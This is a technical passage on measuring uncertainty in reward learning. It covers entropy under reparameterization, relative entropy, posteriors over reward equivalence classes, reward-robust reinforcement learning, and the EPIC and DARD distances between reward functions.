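The entropy of a discrete distribution does not have this defect, because it depends only on the probabilities of the outcomes and not on their labels. Jaynes (1968) points out in *Prior Probabilities* that Claude Shannon's theorem justifying entropy as a measure of information holds only for discrete distributions, and that the continuous formula "is not the result of any derivation". Jaynes derives a continuous formula by starting from a discrete distribution and letting the number of points grow, an argument he first published in 1963.

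Place n points along the range of x, and let m(x) be their density, scaled so that it integrates to 1. Neighbouring points near x are then 1/(n m(x)) apart, and each carries a probability of about p(x)/(n m(x)). Putting these probabilities into the discrete formula gives

H ≈ ln n − ∫ p(x) ln [p(x)/m(x)] dx

The first term grows without limit but is the same for every belief. Dropping it leaves the corrected measure, which goes by the name of the limiting density of discrete points:

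H_c = −∫ p(x) ln [p(x)/m(x)] dx

Differential entropy is the case where m is constant, meaning that the points are evenly spaced in whichever parameter the designer happened to choose.

Computing the posterior on a grid makes the distribution discrete, but the designer still chooses a parameterization when she chooses the grid's spacing. Suppose she uses 1,000 possible weights between 0 and 1. If they are evenly spaced in w, belief P covers 500 of them and belief Q covers 400. If they are evenly spaced in w², the discrete entropies of P and Q are about the same as those of uniform distributions over 184 and 633 grid points, respectively.

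### Relative entropy

Apart from its sign, H_c is the relative entropy of p with respect to m, also known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Kullback and Leibler (1951), in *On information and sufficiency*, introduced it as a generalization of Shannon's definition of information. For two densities p and q,

D(p‖q) = ∫ p(x) ln [p(x)/q(x)] dx

It is zero if the two are the same and positive otherwise.

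**Theorem.** Relative entropy does not change under a smooth one-to-one change of parameters.

**Proof.** By the change-of-variables rule, both densities at a given reward function are divided by the same number, |det J|. Their ratio stays the same, and so does its logarithm. The average of that logarithm under p is also unchanged, since p gives every set of reward functions the same probability in either description. ∎

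If the designer takes a uniform distribution over w on (0, 1) as her reference, the relative entropies of P and Q are 0.69 and 0.92 nats, and they don't change if she rewrites everything in terms of w² or ln w. A higher relative entropy means a more definite belief, so Q is more definite under her reference. A colleague whose reference is uniform over w² gets 1.69 and 0.46 nats, again regardless of the parameter used, so P is more definite under that reference. They still disagree, but each has now stated the assumption behind the answer.

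### Choosing a reference measure

The prior is the obvious candidate for the reference distribution, because every Bayesian analysis already has one. The relative entropy of the posterior with respect to the prior measures how far the data have moved the designer's beliefs, not how narrow those beliefs have become. If the prior and posterior for a weight are Gaussians with standard deviation 1 and means 0 and 3, the relative entropy is 4.5 nats, although the posterior is no narrower than the prior. Two teams that start from different priors also can't compare their figures directly.

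Jaynes wanted a reference that depends only on what is known about the problem. He observes that, if we know only the range of a parameter, the belief with the highest H_c is m itself. Choosing m therefore amounts to saying what complete ignorance looks like, which statisticians had argued about for two centuries. His proposal is to look for changes to the problem that an ignorant person wouldn't notice. Suppose we know nothing about the scale c of a reward function, not even its unit. If we restate the scale as ac, for any positive constant a, we are as ignorant as before, so the same function f must describe our belief. The change-of-variables rule then requires

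f(c) = a f(ac)

and the only solutions are constants divided by c. This reference counts the range from 1 to 10 as equal to the range from 10 to 100, and it corresponds to the ln w row of the table. Jaynes notes that Harold Jeffreys had already suggested it for positive parameters because it keeps the same form if one replaces the parameter by a power of it.

The integral of 1/c over all positive numbers is infinite, so this reference isn't a probability distribution. Multiplying it by any constant shifts every H_c by the same amount, so differences in H_c between beliefs are still meaningful, but there is no natural zero. The argument for 1/c also holds only if the analyst doesn't know the unit of reward. If the analyst knows the rationality coefficient α per dollar, reward scales of 100 and 1 lead to very different predicted choices, and the symmetry that led to 1/c no longer holds.

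The general Jeffreys prior uses the likelihood instead of a symmetry. It is proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the probabilities of the data respond to a small change in the parameter. With several parameters, the determinant of the Fisher information matrix replaces the Fisher information. Changing the parameter divides the Fisher information by the square of the new parameter's derivative with respect to the old one. The square root therefore changes as a density does, and the prior describes the same belief in any coordinates. Roughly, it gives equal weight to regions with equal numbers of reward functions that could be distinguished using the data.

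For the comparison between two actions, the Fisher information about the advantage D is

I(D) = α² p(1 − p), where p = 1 / (1 + exp(−αD))

With α = 1, the square root is 0.5 at D = 0 and 0.08 at D = 5. The reference gives a small interval around 0 about six times as much weight as an interval of the same width around 5, because a person who strongly prefers one action answers almost identically whether D is 5 or 5.5.

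This causes two problems for reward learning. First, the reference changes with the kind of feedback. If the person gave numerical ratings of the advantage with a fixed amount of noise, the Fisher information would be constant and the reference flat, so the same belief about D would receive a different H_c. Second, and more seriously, the answers don't depend on the average reward u, so the Fisher information about u is zero, and so is the determinant of the information matrix for u and D together. The formula then gives zero everywhere, which leaves no prior to use. This happens whenever the data leave open a continuous freedom such as shaping, so the designer must first merge the reward functions that the data can't distinguish, including any that differ in ways that matter to her.

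Using a bounded set of parameters with no preferred direction still involves a choice of surface. A designer who doesn't care about scale might fix the length of the weight vector, which confines the weights to a sphere. *The source of prior distributions* discusses a similar case and points out that one could equally well use the surface of a cube, where a uniform distribution is different. With two weights, the sphere is a circle and the cube is a square. Suppose one belief covers a degree of angle where the weights are almost equal, and another covers a degree where the second weight is almost zero. Both cover the same length of the circle. On the square, the first belief lies near a corner, where a degree takes up twice as much of the edge, so its entropy is 0.69 nats higher than the second's.

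### Why information gain escapes the objection

Information gain, the expected reduction in entropy from an observation, does not need a reference measure. It equals the mutual information between the parameters θ and the answer A, which is itself a relative entropy:

I(θ; A) = D( p(θ, A) ‖ p(θ) p(A) )

Reparameterizing θ divides p(θ, A) and p(θ) by the same factor, so the theorem applies and the mutual information stays the same. The same result follows from the entropies. The prior entropy gains E[ln |det J|]. The entropy after each answer gains the average of ln |det J| under that answer's posterior, and averaging this over the possible answers gives E[ln |det J|] again, so the two terms cancel when we subtract the expected posterior entropy from the prior entropy.

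But they cancel only on average. Suppose the designer gives P and Q a probability of one half each, and a single answer will tell her which interval contains w. The information gain is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, but the drop in differential entropy after each answer depends on the parameter.

| Parameter | Drop if w is in (0, 0.5) | Drop if w is in (0.6, 1) | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
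| w² | 1.31 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| w³ | 2.04 | −0.65 | 0.69 |

In terms of w³, the second answer raises the entropy, even though it rules out half of the designer's prior probability. So when a researcher reports that the entropy of a reward posterior fell by some number of nats, that number depends on her choice of parameters, although linear changes of parameters don't affect it. The relative entropy of the posterior with respect to the prior is safer, since it is 0.69 nats after either answer and in every row. Its average over the possible answers is the information gain.

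Information gain still counts useless information, such as the more precise knowledge of u that separates belief C from belief B in the two-action example.

### Neural reward models

The change-of-variables rule requires a one-to-one map, and a neural network doesn't provide one, because many settings of its weights compute the same reward function. In a network with one layer of 100 hidden units, swapping two units along with their connections changes the list of weights but not the output, so in general every reward function has at least 100! copies in weight space, one for each ordering of the units. If the prior treats all units alike, the exact posterior is spread equally over these copies. An approximate posterior that covers only one copy, with no overlap with the others, can represent the same belief about rewards, but its differential entropy is lower by ln 100!, or about 364 nats.

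The weights can also vary continuously without changing the reward function. Many networks use units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying all the parameters that feed into such a unit by 10, and dividing its outgoing weight by 10, leaves the network's output unchanged. If the unit has 20 incoming parameters and one outgoing weight, rescaling every draw from a posterior this way adds 19 ln 10, or 43.7 nats, to the differential entropy, even though each draw still computes the same reward function.

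Information gain is again the same whether we measure it over weights or over reward functions. A person's answer A depends on the weights θ only through the reward function f that those weights compute, so p(A|θ) = p(A|f). The ratio p(A|θ)/p(A) therefore has the same average logarithm over weights as over functions, and I(θ; A) = I(f; A). This is a case of a general result about sufficient statistics, which are summaries that keep everything in the data that bears on the quantity of interest. Kullback and Leibler showed that processing data never increases the information in them and leaves it unchanged only if the summary is sufficient, and lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give the version for mutual information. Here f is a sufficient summary of θ for predicting the answer.

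Relative entropy needs more care. Ghurye (1968), in *Information and Sufficient Sub-fields*, extended Kullback and Leibler's results and proved that the information lost in such a reduction equals the conditional information. For a posterior q and a prior p over the weights, this means

D(q(θ)‖p(θ)) = D(q(f)‖p(f)) + E[D(q(θ|f)‖p(θ|f))]

where the average in the last term is over reward functions drawn from q. The last term measures how far the posterior differs from the prior in how it divides probability among the copies of a single function. Under exact Bayesian updating it is zero, because copies have the same likelihood. For the approximate posterior that covers one ordering of the hidden units, it is 364 nats. Since practical methods for large networks are all approximate, a relative entropy computed from their weights can consist mostly of this term. Computing it from the reward functions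 removes the term, but two reward functions that differ only by shaping still count as different.

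## The posterior over equivalence classes

The remaining step is to move the distribution from reward functions to the equivalence classes that contain them. Write k(R) for the class of a reward function R. The class-level posterior gives each set B of classes the total posterior probability of the reward functions in those classes:

P(B | data) = P(k(R) ∈ B | data)

To compute the posterior over equivalence classes, the designer draws reward functions from the reward posterior and replaces each draw with a label for its class. A convenient label is one member of the class, chosen by a fixed rule. Replacing reward functions with such representatives is called canonicalization. This method works with any sampler because it doesn't require a formula for the density. In the two-action example, the class-level posterior for shaping is the distribution of the advantage D. In the environment with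 32 states and 4 actions, the label for shaping and S'-redistribution consists of 96 numbers.

If the classes also merge rewards that differ only by positive scaling, only the sign of D distinguishes one class from another. The class-level posterior in the two-action example is then discrete. Its entropy is almost zero in belief A and 0.69 nats in beliefs B and C, just below the maximum for two outcomes, so it ranks the beliefs in the order we wanted. In most problems, however, the classes form a continuum, and measuring the spread takes more care.

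### Splitting the entropy

For a discrete distribution, the entropy of the reward function splits exactly into two parts:

H(R) = H(k) + H(R | k)

The first part is the uncertainty about the class. The second is the uncertainty about the member of the class, averaged over the classes. Suppose a designer considers four reward functions equally likely, and they give the two actions rewards of (1, 0), (2, 1), (3, 2) and (0, 1). The first three all have D = 1, so they form one class with probability 3/4, and the fourth forms another with probability 1/4. The total entropy is 1.386 nats, of which 0.562 is uncertainty about the class and 0.824 is uncertainty about the member.

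The same split holds for differential entropy if some coordinates label the class and the others give the position inside it. In the two-action example these are D and u:

h(u, D) = h(D) + h(u | D)

| Belief | Raw entropy (nats) | Between classes | Within classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.84 | −0.88 | 3.72 |
| B | 2.84 | 3.72 | −0.88 |
| C | 0.54 | 3.72 | −3.19 |

The middle column puts A well below B and C, and it no longer rewards the designer for learning u more precisely.

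### What happens inside a class

Data that can't distinguish the members of a class leave the distribution among them as it was.

**Theorem.** Suppose the likelihood is the same for all members of each class. Then the data do not change the distribution within each class, and the relative entropy of the posterior with respect to the prior is the same whether computed over reward functions or over classes.

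**Proof.** Let t be the position of a reward function inside its class k, and write the prior as p(k) p(t | k). The likelihood depends only on k, so call it L(k). By Bayes' rule, the posterior is

p(k, t | data) = p(k) p(t | k) L(k) / Z

where Z is the average of L(k) under the prior. Integrating over t gives p(k | data) = p(k) L(k) / Z. Dividing the first expression by the second leaves p(t | k), which is the prior distribution inside the class. For the second claim, note that the ratio of posterior to prior is L(k)/Z both for reward functions and for classes. Relative entropy is the posterior average of the logarithm of this ratio, so it is the same in both cases. ∎

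We can check this with the four candidates. Suppose a person with α = 1 says that action 1 is better. That answer has a probability of 0.73 if D = 1 and 0.27 if D = −1, so the probability of the first class rises from 0.75 to 0.89. Its three members remain equally likely. The relative entropy is 0.063 nats whether we compute it from the four reward functions or the two classes.

The entropy over classes falls by 0.22 nats but the raw entropy by only 0.06, because probability has moved into the class with more members, which increases the within-class part of the raw entropy. If the person keeps answering until the designer is certain that D = 1, the entropy over classes falls to zero, but the raw entropy is still ln 3, or 1.10 nats.

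If every answer a system can get depends only on the equivalence class, information gain, like relative entropy, is the same over reward functions as over classes. The system can then use it to pick questions without first merging equivalent reward functions. If the system can also ask for absolute ratings, which depend on u, it needs to compute information gain over classes to avoid asking questions whose answers don't help identify the class.

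The theorem fails if the designer merges reward functions that the data can distinguish. This happens, for example, if the designer merges reward functions that differ only by a positive scale factor when α is known. Suppose D is either 1 or 2, with equal probability. Both values make action 1 better, so they belong to the same class, and there is nothing to learn about which class is right. But a person's choices will eventually reveal the value of D, and the relative entropy for reward functions then reaches ln 2. The theorem also fails if the designer merges reward functions that differ only by shaping and people compare short clips that end in different states.

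### Unlimited data and the prior

Statisticians study this situation as partial identification, where even unlimited data narrow the quantity of interest only to a set of values. Gustafson (2011), in *Bayesian Inference in Partially Identified Models*, considers data that depend on the parameters θ only through a summary φ. As the data grow, the posterior concentrates on a single value of φ, while the distribution of θ given φ stays the same as in the prior. If θ is the reward function and φ is its equivalence class, this is the first half of the theorem in the limit of unlimited data.

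Beliefs about u can still change. Suppose r1 and r2 are independent and centred on zero, with variances of 1 and 9. Then D has variance 10 and u has variance 2.5. D and u are correlated, because a large D probably comes from a very negative r2. If unlimited comparisons show that D = 5, the mean of u moves from 0 to −2 and its variance falls to 0.9, even though no answer depended on u. The designer's prior allows r2 to vary more, so Bayes' rule assigns most of the difference to r2, giving expected rewards of 0.5 for r1 and −4.5 for r2.

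Poirier (1998) points out in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models* that a proper prior always makes such an analysis possible, but that the prior and posterior will be identical for some quantities. One of them here is 9r1 + r2, which is uncorrelated with D and, since everything is Gaussian, independent of it.

Poirier also warns that improper priors, whose total probability is infinite, can lead to improper posteriors. A flat prior over the whole plane of r1 and r2 is an example. No number of comparisons narrows u, so the posterior can't be normalized. Mapping the posterior to classes doesn't help, because every interval of D corresponds to an infinitely long strip of the plane. The designer needs either a proper prior over reward functions or a prior placed directly on D.

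If the agent can decline the task for a reward of zero, the part of the belief that comes only from the prior will affect its decision. With D = 5, the designer above gives action 1 a 70% chance of being better than declining. A colleague who has the same unlimited data but swaps the two variances expects r1 to be 4.5 and is practically certain that action 1 is better. They agree completely about D, so further comparisons will not settle their disagreement.

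Gustafson examines whether such a prior-driven belief is worth having. One example is a medical trial in which some people ignore their assignment. The trial never shows how those who always refuse the treatment would have done with it, or how those who always obtain it would have done without it. If 60% of people comply, even unlimited data can only narrow the treatment's average effect on the probability of a response to an interval of width 0.4. In 10,000 simulated cases, the limiting posterior's density at the true effect was typically about 12% higher than that of a uniform distribution over the interval, and about 18% higher than that of the prior cut off at the interval's ends. The posterior's shape within the interval was therefore useful, but the simulation drew the true values from the same prior that the analysis used. A designer whose prior is wrong has no assurance of this benefit,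 and her data can't reveal errors inside a class.

### Mapping and conditioning

The designer can also remove shaped copies by picking a normal form, such as r2 = 0, and conditioning her belief on the reward function having that form. With the variances of 1 and 9, this changes her belief about which class the reward function is in, so it isn't equivalent to mapping, even though every class contains exactly one reward function with r2 = 0.

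| Method | Variance of D |
|---|---|
| Mapping to classes | 10 |
| Conditioning on r2 = 0 | 1 |
| Conditioning on r1 = 0 | 9 |
| Conditioning on r1 + r2 = 0 | 3.6 |
| Conditioning on 9r1 + r2 = 0 | 10 |

On a plot of r1 against r2, each class is a diagonal line. Mapping adds up all the probability along each diagonal, while conditioning takes the density only at the point where the diagonal crosses the normal form. If the normal form sets r2 = 0, the class with D = 5 is represented only by the reward function (5, 0), which is very unlikely when r1 has a standard deviation of 1. Far more of this class's probability lies near (0.5, −4.5), and conditioning leaves it out.

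The two methods agree if the point of crossing is equally typical of every class. This holds for the normal form 9r1 + r2 = 0, because 9r1 + r2 is independent of D. But this normal form depends on the prior, so one can't find it from the rewards alone.

Suppose a person now directly rates the advantage as 3, with noise variance 1. The posterior mean of D is 2.73 if the designer mapped her prior to classes and 1.50 if she conditioned it on r2 = 0. After 100 such ratings averaging 3, the means are 3.00 and 2.97. The mistake of conditioning on r2 = 0 therefore has the largest effect when data are scarce, which is also when a measure of uncertainty is most useful.

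This comes from a puzzle in probability theory, the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox. Suppose we choose a point uniformly on a sphere and learn that it lies on a certain great circle through the poles. If we treat the circle as the limit of thin bands of constant width, the point is equally likely to be anywhere on it. If we treat it as the limit of thin slices between neighbouring meridians, the point is more likely to be near the equator, because the slices narrow to nothing at the poles. The circle has probability zero, so the ordinary rule for conditional probability would divide by zero. We have to condition on events of positive probability that shrink to the circle, and the answer depends on which events we choose.

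The same thing happens on the line r2 = 0. As ε shrinks to 0, the variance of D tends to 1, as in the table, if we condition on the bands where |r2| < ε. It tends to 2 if we condition on the wedges where |r2| < ε|r1|, which are wider where |r1| is larger. A designer who conditions on r2 = 0 therefore needs to specify which limit she means.

Mapping has no such ambiguity, because it uses only the probabilities of sets of reward functions. The theorem conditions on a class, which usually also has probability zero, but the map determines how to take the limit. We condition on all the classes with D between d and d + ε and let ε shrink to zero. Relabelling the classes smoothly, for example by D³ instead of D, gives the same distribution inside almost every class.

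Fixing r2 = 0 is right if the designer knows that r2 is zero. It's also harmless if she stores each class as (D, 0) and chooses her prior for D with that in mind. But it's a mistake to take a prior meant for whole reward functions and keep only the slice in normal form.

### Entropy after canonicalization

Merging removes the within-class part of the entropy, but the between-class part still depends on the coordinates. In the two-action example, each class could be represented by (D, 0) or (D/2, −D/2). When D changes by 1, the first moves a distance of 1 and the second a distance of 1/√2. If the designer measures entropy by length along these lines, the second gives an entropy lower by ln √2, or about 0.35 nats. This shift is the same for every belief, as with any linear change of parameters.

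Comparisons between beliefs can change if the designer also treats reward functions that differ only by positive scaling as equivalent, because she then has to divide each reward function by some measure of its size. Amin and Singh, for example, divide by the difference between the highest and lowest reward. Another option is to divide by a norm, or length. For one decision with three actions, (x, y, 0) can represent each shaping class, where x and y are the advantages of actions 1 and 2 over action 3. Dividing by √(x² + y²) then puts every reward function except (0, 0, 0) on a circle, and the angle labels the class.

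Suppose one belief covers one degree around 0 degrees, where action 1 is clearly best and the other two are almost equal. Another covers one degree around 90 degrees, where action 2 is clearly best. Both have an entropy of −4.05 nats. A colleague who thinks differences in y matter more replaces y with 3y before dividing by the length. The first arc is now about three degrees wide and the second about a third of a degree, so their entropies are −2.95 and −5.15 nats, a difference of 2.2 nats. Even if the second arc had started twice as wide as the first, it would now be narrower.

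Representatives such as (D/2, −D/2) have two coordinates but lie on a line, which has no area, so their differential entropy in two dimensions is minus infinity. A program that fits a Gaussian may return a finite value instead, because programmers often add a small constant to the variances to keep the calculation stable. That value depends mostly on the constant. If D has variance 10, adding 0.000001 to both variances gives an entropy of −3.27 nats, and adding a constant a thousand times smaller gives −6.72. With 32 states and 4 actions, one reward per state and action, and shaping removed, 32 of the 128 directions have zero variance, and the same change in the constant would lower the entropy by about 110 nats. Computing the entropy in 96 coordinates avoids this.

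A flat prior over reward functions does not stay flat over classes. If r1 and r2 are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the possible reward functions fill a square, and those with the same difference D lie on a line parallel to the diagonal. The line is longest at D = 0 and shrinks to a point at D = 1 and D = −1. The density of D is therefore a triangle, 1 − |D|, and the prior puts 75% probability on a difference smaller than 0.5 in either direction. A designer who chooses this prior to be neutral is therefore assuming that the two actions probably have similar rewards.

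The raw entropy of this flat prior is zero, the sum of 0.5 nats between classes and −0.5 nats within them. Removing the redundant coordinate therefore raises the entropy from zero to 0.5 nats, and a designer who expects merging equivalent rewards always to lower it will misread the result.

The relative entropy between the class-level posterior and prior does not depend on the choice of coordinates, but the designer still has to justify the prior. The triangle shows that she should examine the prior after mapping rewards to equivalence classes, not before.

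### Uncertainty sets without probabilities

Some methods describe uncertainty about rewards with a set instead of a distribution. In reward-robust reinforcement learning, the designer specifies a set U of plausible reward functions and looks for the policy whose worst expected return over the set is highest:

max over π of min over R in U of J(π)

Reward-robust reinforcement learning can be viewed as a game in which an adversary picks the reward function. Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the adversary wastes effort on reward functions that differ only by shaping, so they replace each reward function in the set U with a representative of its shaping class.

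Their toy problem is almost the two-action example, where U is the square with r1 and r2 both between 0 and 1. Projecting the square gives a line of representatives, (D, 0) or (D/2, −D/2) depending on the normal form, with D between −1 and 1. This projection corresponds to mapping. Conditioning would correspond to keeping only the members of the square that are already in normal form. If the normal form requires r1 + r2 = 0, the only such member is (0, 0).

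The paper's main theorem is that every policy has the same worst-case return over the projected set as over U. The proof relies on each reward function giving the same expected return as its representative. Shaping normally adds the constant −E[Φ(s0)] to the expected return, but Liu and colleagues set this constant to zero by convention, noting that one can add a common start state with zero potential.

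The equality depends on that convention, as the toy problem shows if we change only r1 and r2.

| Set | Worst return if the agent always takes action 1 | Best policy in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Square | 0 | All policies tie |
| (D, 0) | −1 | Always take action 2 |
| (D/2, −D/2) | −1/2 | Take each action half the time |

Without the convention, the policy the method recommends depends on an arbitrary choice of representative. The adversary compares returns across reward functions, so shaping that raises returns under one reward function by a constant and lowers them under another changes the comparison.

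With the convention, shaping can still add the same amount to r1 and r2, but later rewards must offset that amount. For example, (0.2, 0.7) becomes (−0.5, 0) followed by later rewards worth 0.7 at the start. Always taking action 1 still earns 0.2, as the theorem requires. But the representative must now include both 0.7 and D, so the projected set has two dimensions, like the square. The paper presents this set as one-dimensional, which is correct for ranking policies but doesn't preserve their worst-case returns. Projection can still reduce the number of dimensions in larger problems, because the potentials of all the other states remain free.

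A designer who minimizes worst-case regret instead of maximizing worst-case return doesn't need the convention, because shaping preserves the gap in return between any two policies. In the toy problem, always taking action 1 has a worst-case regret of 1 for all three sets, and taking each action half the time minimizes it for all three.

Liu and colleagues first test the method in a small grid world, where they can solve the game directly. The agent loses 0.01 per step and receives 1 for reaching the far corner, and the adversary can change the rewards by a vector of length up to 5. Over 300 rounds of policy updates, with 20 adversary steps in each, the projected version reached a substantially higher worst-case return than the standard version. In the standard version, a significant share of the adversary's movement was in shaping directions, which Liu and colleagues attribute to noise and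 approximate optimization. However, their formula for this share also counts changes to the potential of the start state, which lower the return of every policy equally. Some of this movement may therefore actually lower the worst-case return, though it doesn't affect how policies rank.

For larger tasks, the paper uses known results to avoid solving the game. For certain uncertainty sets, the worst-case return equals an ordinary return plus a bonus for random behaviour or minus a penalty for departing from a reference policy. A neural network learns the potential to subtract from the reward, and a standard learning algorithm then trains on the modified reward. Across five simulated robots, two Atari games and a robotic hand that manipulates a pen, the projected version scored higher on the original reward in every case. The gains ranged from 9% to 38% with the bonus and from 12% to 108%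 with the penalty. Each figure is an average over five training runs, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap for Pong.

The most informative experiment trains a simulated two-legged walker on perturbed rewards. The researchers added part of the shaping they had removed back to the projected reward. All five resulting reward functions rank policies identically, and the walker got the same amount of training on each.

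| Share of the removed shaping put back | Return (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| None | −188 ± 9 |
| 25% | −197 ± 15 |
| 50% | −207 ± 12 |
| 75% | −252 ± 19 |
| All | −260 ± 16 |

A perfect optimizer would do equally well with all of these equivalent rewards, so the differences come from the learning process. Redundancy among them can therefore make learning harder in practice, even though it doesn't change which policy is best. It is less clear that uncertainty about the reward causes this difficulty, because the projected reward is itself a shaped reward and may just be easier to learn from.

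Liu and colleagues tried to rule this out by adding a random potential, which gave −226 ± 37. That interval overlaps those of both the projected and the original reward, and a random potential is a poor substitute for a helpful one. They also compared two rules for choosing the representative. The rule matched to the uncertainty set gave −188 ± 9 and an ordinary least-squares projection gave −199 ± 9, so there is little evidence here that the choice of rule matters. Both rules remove only shaping, and the paper leaves S'-redistribution and positive scaling to future work. Its projected sets can therefore still contain reward functions that rank all policies the same way.

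## EPIC, DARD and STARC distances between rewards

Moving a posterior to equivalence classes doesn't tell us how wide it is, because differential entropy over classes still depends on the coordinates. We can instead measure how far apart the likely reward functions are, but this requires a distance that ignores differences that don't affect how policies are ranked. Euclidean distance doesn't ignore them. In the two-action example, the rewards (1, 0) and (10, 0) are 9 apart although they rank all policies the same way, while (0.01, 0) and (0, 0.01) are only 0.014 apart and rank them in opposite orders.

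EPIC (2020), DARD (2022) and STARC (2023) are distances designed to avoid this. They share a recipe:

1. Canonicalize each reward function, which removes shaping.
2. Normalize the result by dividing it by its size, which removes positive scaling.
3. Measure the distance between the two results.

All three are pseudometrics. They are symmetric, they satisfy the triangle inequality (the distance from R1 to R3 is at most the distance from R1 to R2 plus that from R2 to R3), and two different reward functions can be at distance zero. Gleave and colleagues point out that the triangle inequality is useful when the true reward takes a lot of resources to query. The creators of a benchmark can build one proxy within distance ε of the true reward, and any learned reward's distance from the true reward is then at most ε more than its distance from the proxy.

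### EPIC

EPIC stands for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. The designer picks one distribution over states and one over actions. Let S and S' be independent draws from the first and A a draw from the second. The canonical form of R is

C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S, A, S')]

To see why this removes shaping, add γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward and let m be the average potential E[Φ(S)]. The four terms of the formula then change by

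γΦ(s') − Φ(s), γ(γm − Φ(s')), −(γm − Φ(s)) and −γ(γm − m)

These add up to zero, so R and every shaped version of it have the same canonical form.

EPIC normalizes and measures in one step. Draw transitions from a third distribution, the coverage distribution, and let ρ be the correlation between the two canonical rewards on those transitions. The EPIC distance is the Pearson distance

D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

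which is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, prove that this equals half the straight-line distance between the canonical rewards after each has been scaled to length 1, provided the coverage distribution also draws s, a and s' independently from the distributions used in the canonical form. The correlation is then the cosine of the angle between them.

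The EPIC formula doesn't use the transition function, so two reward functions at distance zero have the same optimal policies in every environment, provided the coverage distribution includes all transitions. Gleave and colleagues give an example with two reward functions for a 3 × 3 grid with a cliff. If moves always succeed, both have the same optimal policy, so an evaluator who only watched trained agents might conclude that the rewards are equivalent. If the agent can slip, the optimal policy for one of them incurs a penalty of 1 to walk further from the cliff. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27.

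Gleave and colleagues also bound the regret. Let π1 and π2 be optimal policies for R1 and R2. Then

J1(π1) − J1(π2) ≤ 16K ‖R1‖ D / (1 − γ)

where ‖R1‖ is the L2 norm of R1, the square root of a sum or average of squares. K measures how well the coverage distribution covers the transitions these policies make. At every time step, neither policy may make any transition with more than K times the probability that the coverage distribution gives it. The bound goes to zero with the distance, but it can be very loose. With 32 states, 4 actions, uniform coverage and γ = 0.95, K can be as large as 4,096, and the factor multiplying ‖R1‖D is then about 1.3 million.

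The experiments are therefore a better guide to whether moderate distances are meaningful. Gleave and colleagues compare EPIC with two simpler methods. The first correlates the returns of whole episodes. This fails when the start state is random, because shaping changes each return by −Φ(s0), and a large enough potential can push the distance towards 0 or 1. The second searches one reward's equivalence class for the member nearest to the other reward. In a task where a point moves along a line, a sparse reward and a shaped version of it should be at distance zero. EPIC put them less than 0.001 apart, while the episode-return method gave 0.56 and the search gave 0.58. The search took 31 hours to run the full set of comparisons, and EPIC took less than two.

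A second experiment uses a maze in which a point has to get round a wall to reach a goal. The researchers learned rewards from synthetic data in four ways and trained new policies on each reward, both in the original maze and in a test maze with the wall in a different place.

| Reward function | EPIC distance, random coverage | Expert coverage | Mixed coverage | Return in training maze | Return in test maze |
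|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Regression on reward labels | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Preference comparisons | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.06 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Adversarial method, states only | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial method, states and actions | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage" | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

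The distance separates the two good learned rewards from the two bad ones, even in the unseen maze. It doesn't reliably rank the good ones, since the reward learned from preferences is further from the true reward than the one learned by regression but gave a better return in the test maze. The adversarial method trains a policy alongside its reward, and those policies scored −5.4 and −5.1 in the training maze. Judging the rewards by these policies would have hidden that the rewards were bad.

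Gleave and colleagues designed the last reward function, Mirage, to make EPIC fail. It is identical to the true reward except near one state on the far side of the wall, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. Random behaviour seldom reaches that state and an expert almost never does, so EPIC detects the difference only when the coverage distribution mixes the two kinds of behaviour. Similarly, if a designer uses EPIC to measure the spread of a posterior and the plausible rewards disagree only in places that the coverage distribution omits, the posterior will look narrow.

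### DARD

EPIC draws S and S' independently, so it evaluates rewards on transitions that can't happen, such as a home robot teleporting across a room. That is reasonable for a reward function written by hand. But a learned reward has never seen such a transition, and its value there is close to arbitrary. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, therefore changed the canonical form to

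C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S'') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S', A, S'')]

In DARD, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance, S' is a next state that the environment could produce from s, and S'' is one it could produce from s'. Shaping cancels as before, and the last step is again the Pearson distance. The transition from S' to S'' in the last term may still be impossible, because S'' follows s' rather than S', but it is usually close to a possible one.

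Wulfe and colleagues tested it with a simulated robot arm that reaches for a target. These are the results when the coverage distribution comes from random behaviour.

| Reward function | DARD distance from true reward | EPIC distance | Return of trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaped true reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | 78.4 |
| Shaped, with noise on impossible transitions | 0.00 | 0.53 | 83.4 |
| Regression, trained on randomly paired states | 0.03 | 0.03 | 80.4 |
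| Regression, trained on real transitions | 0.05 | 0.18 | 82.3 |
| Preference comparisons | 0.06 | 0.17 | 32.8 |

EPIC puts the reward learned from preferences slightly closer to the truth than the one learned by regression, although policies trained on the preference-based reward did far worse. DARD ranks the two rewards correctly, but their distances differ by only 0.01, which is small given how much worse those policies did. EPIC's error comes from the impossible transitions it uses. The regression model trained on randomly paired states was trained on such transitions too, and its EPIC distance was only 0.03. In a second task, where an agent avoids bouncing balls, the same change of training data lowered the EPIC distance from 0.69 to 0.01 while the return hardly changed. However, Wulfe and colleagues had deliberately given those models input features that are unreliable on impossible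 transitions.

DARD needs a model of the environment, but a learned model gave similar results in most cases. Because DARD compares each transition with its neighbours, it measures mostly noise when neighbouring transitions have almost the same reward, as in robotics tasks with small time steps and smooth rewards.

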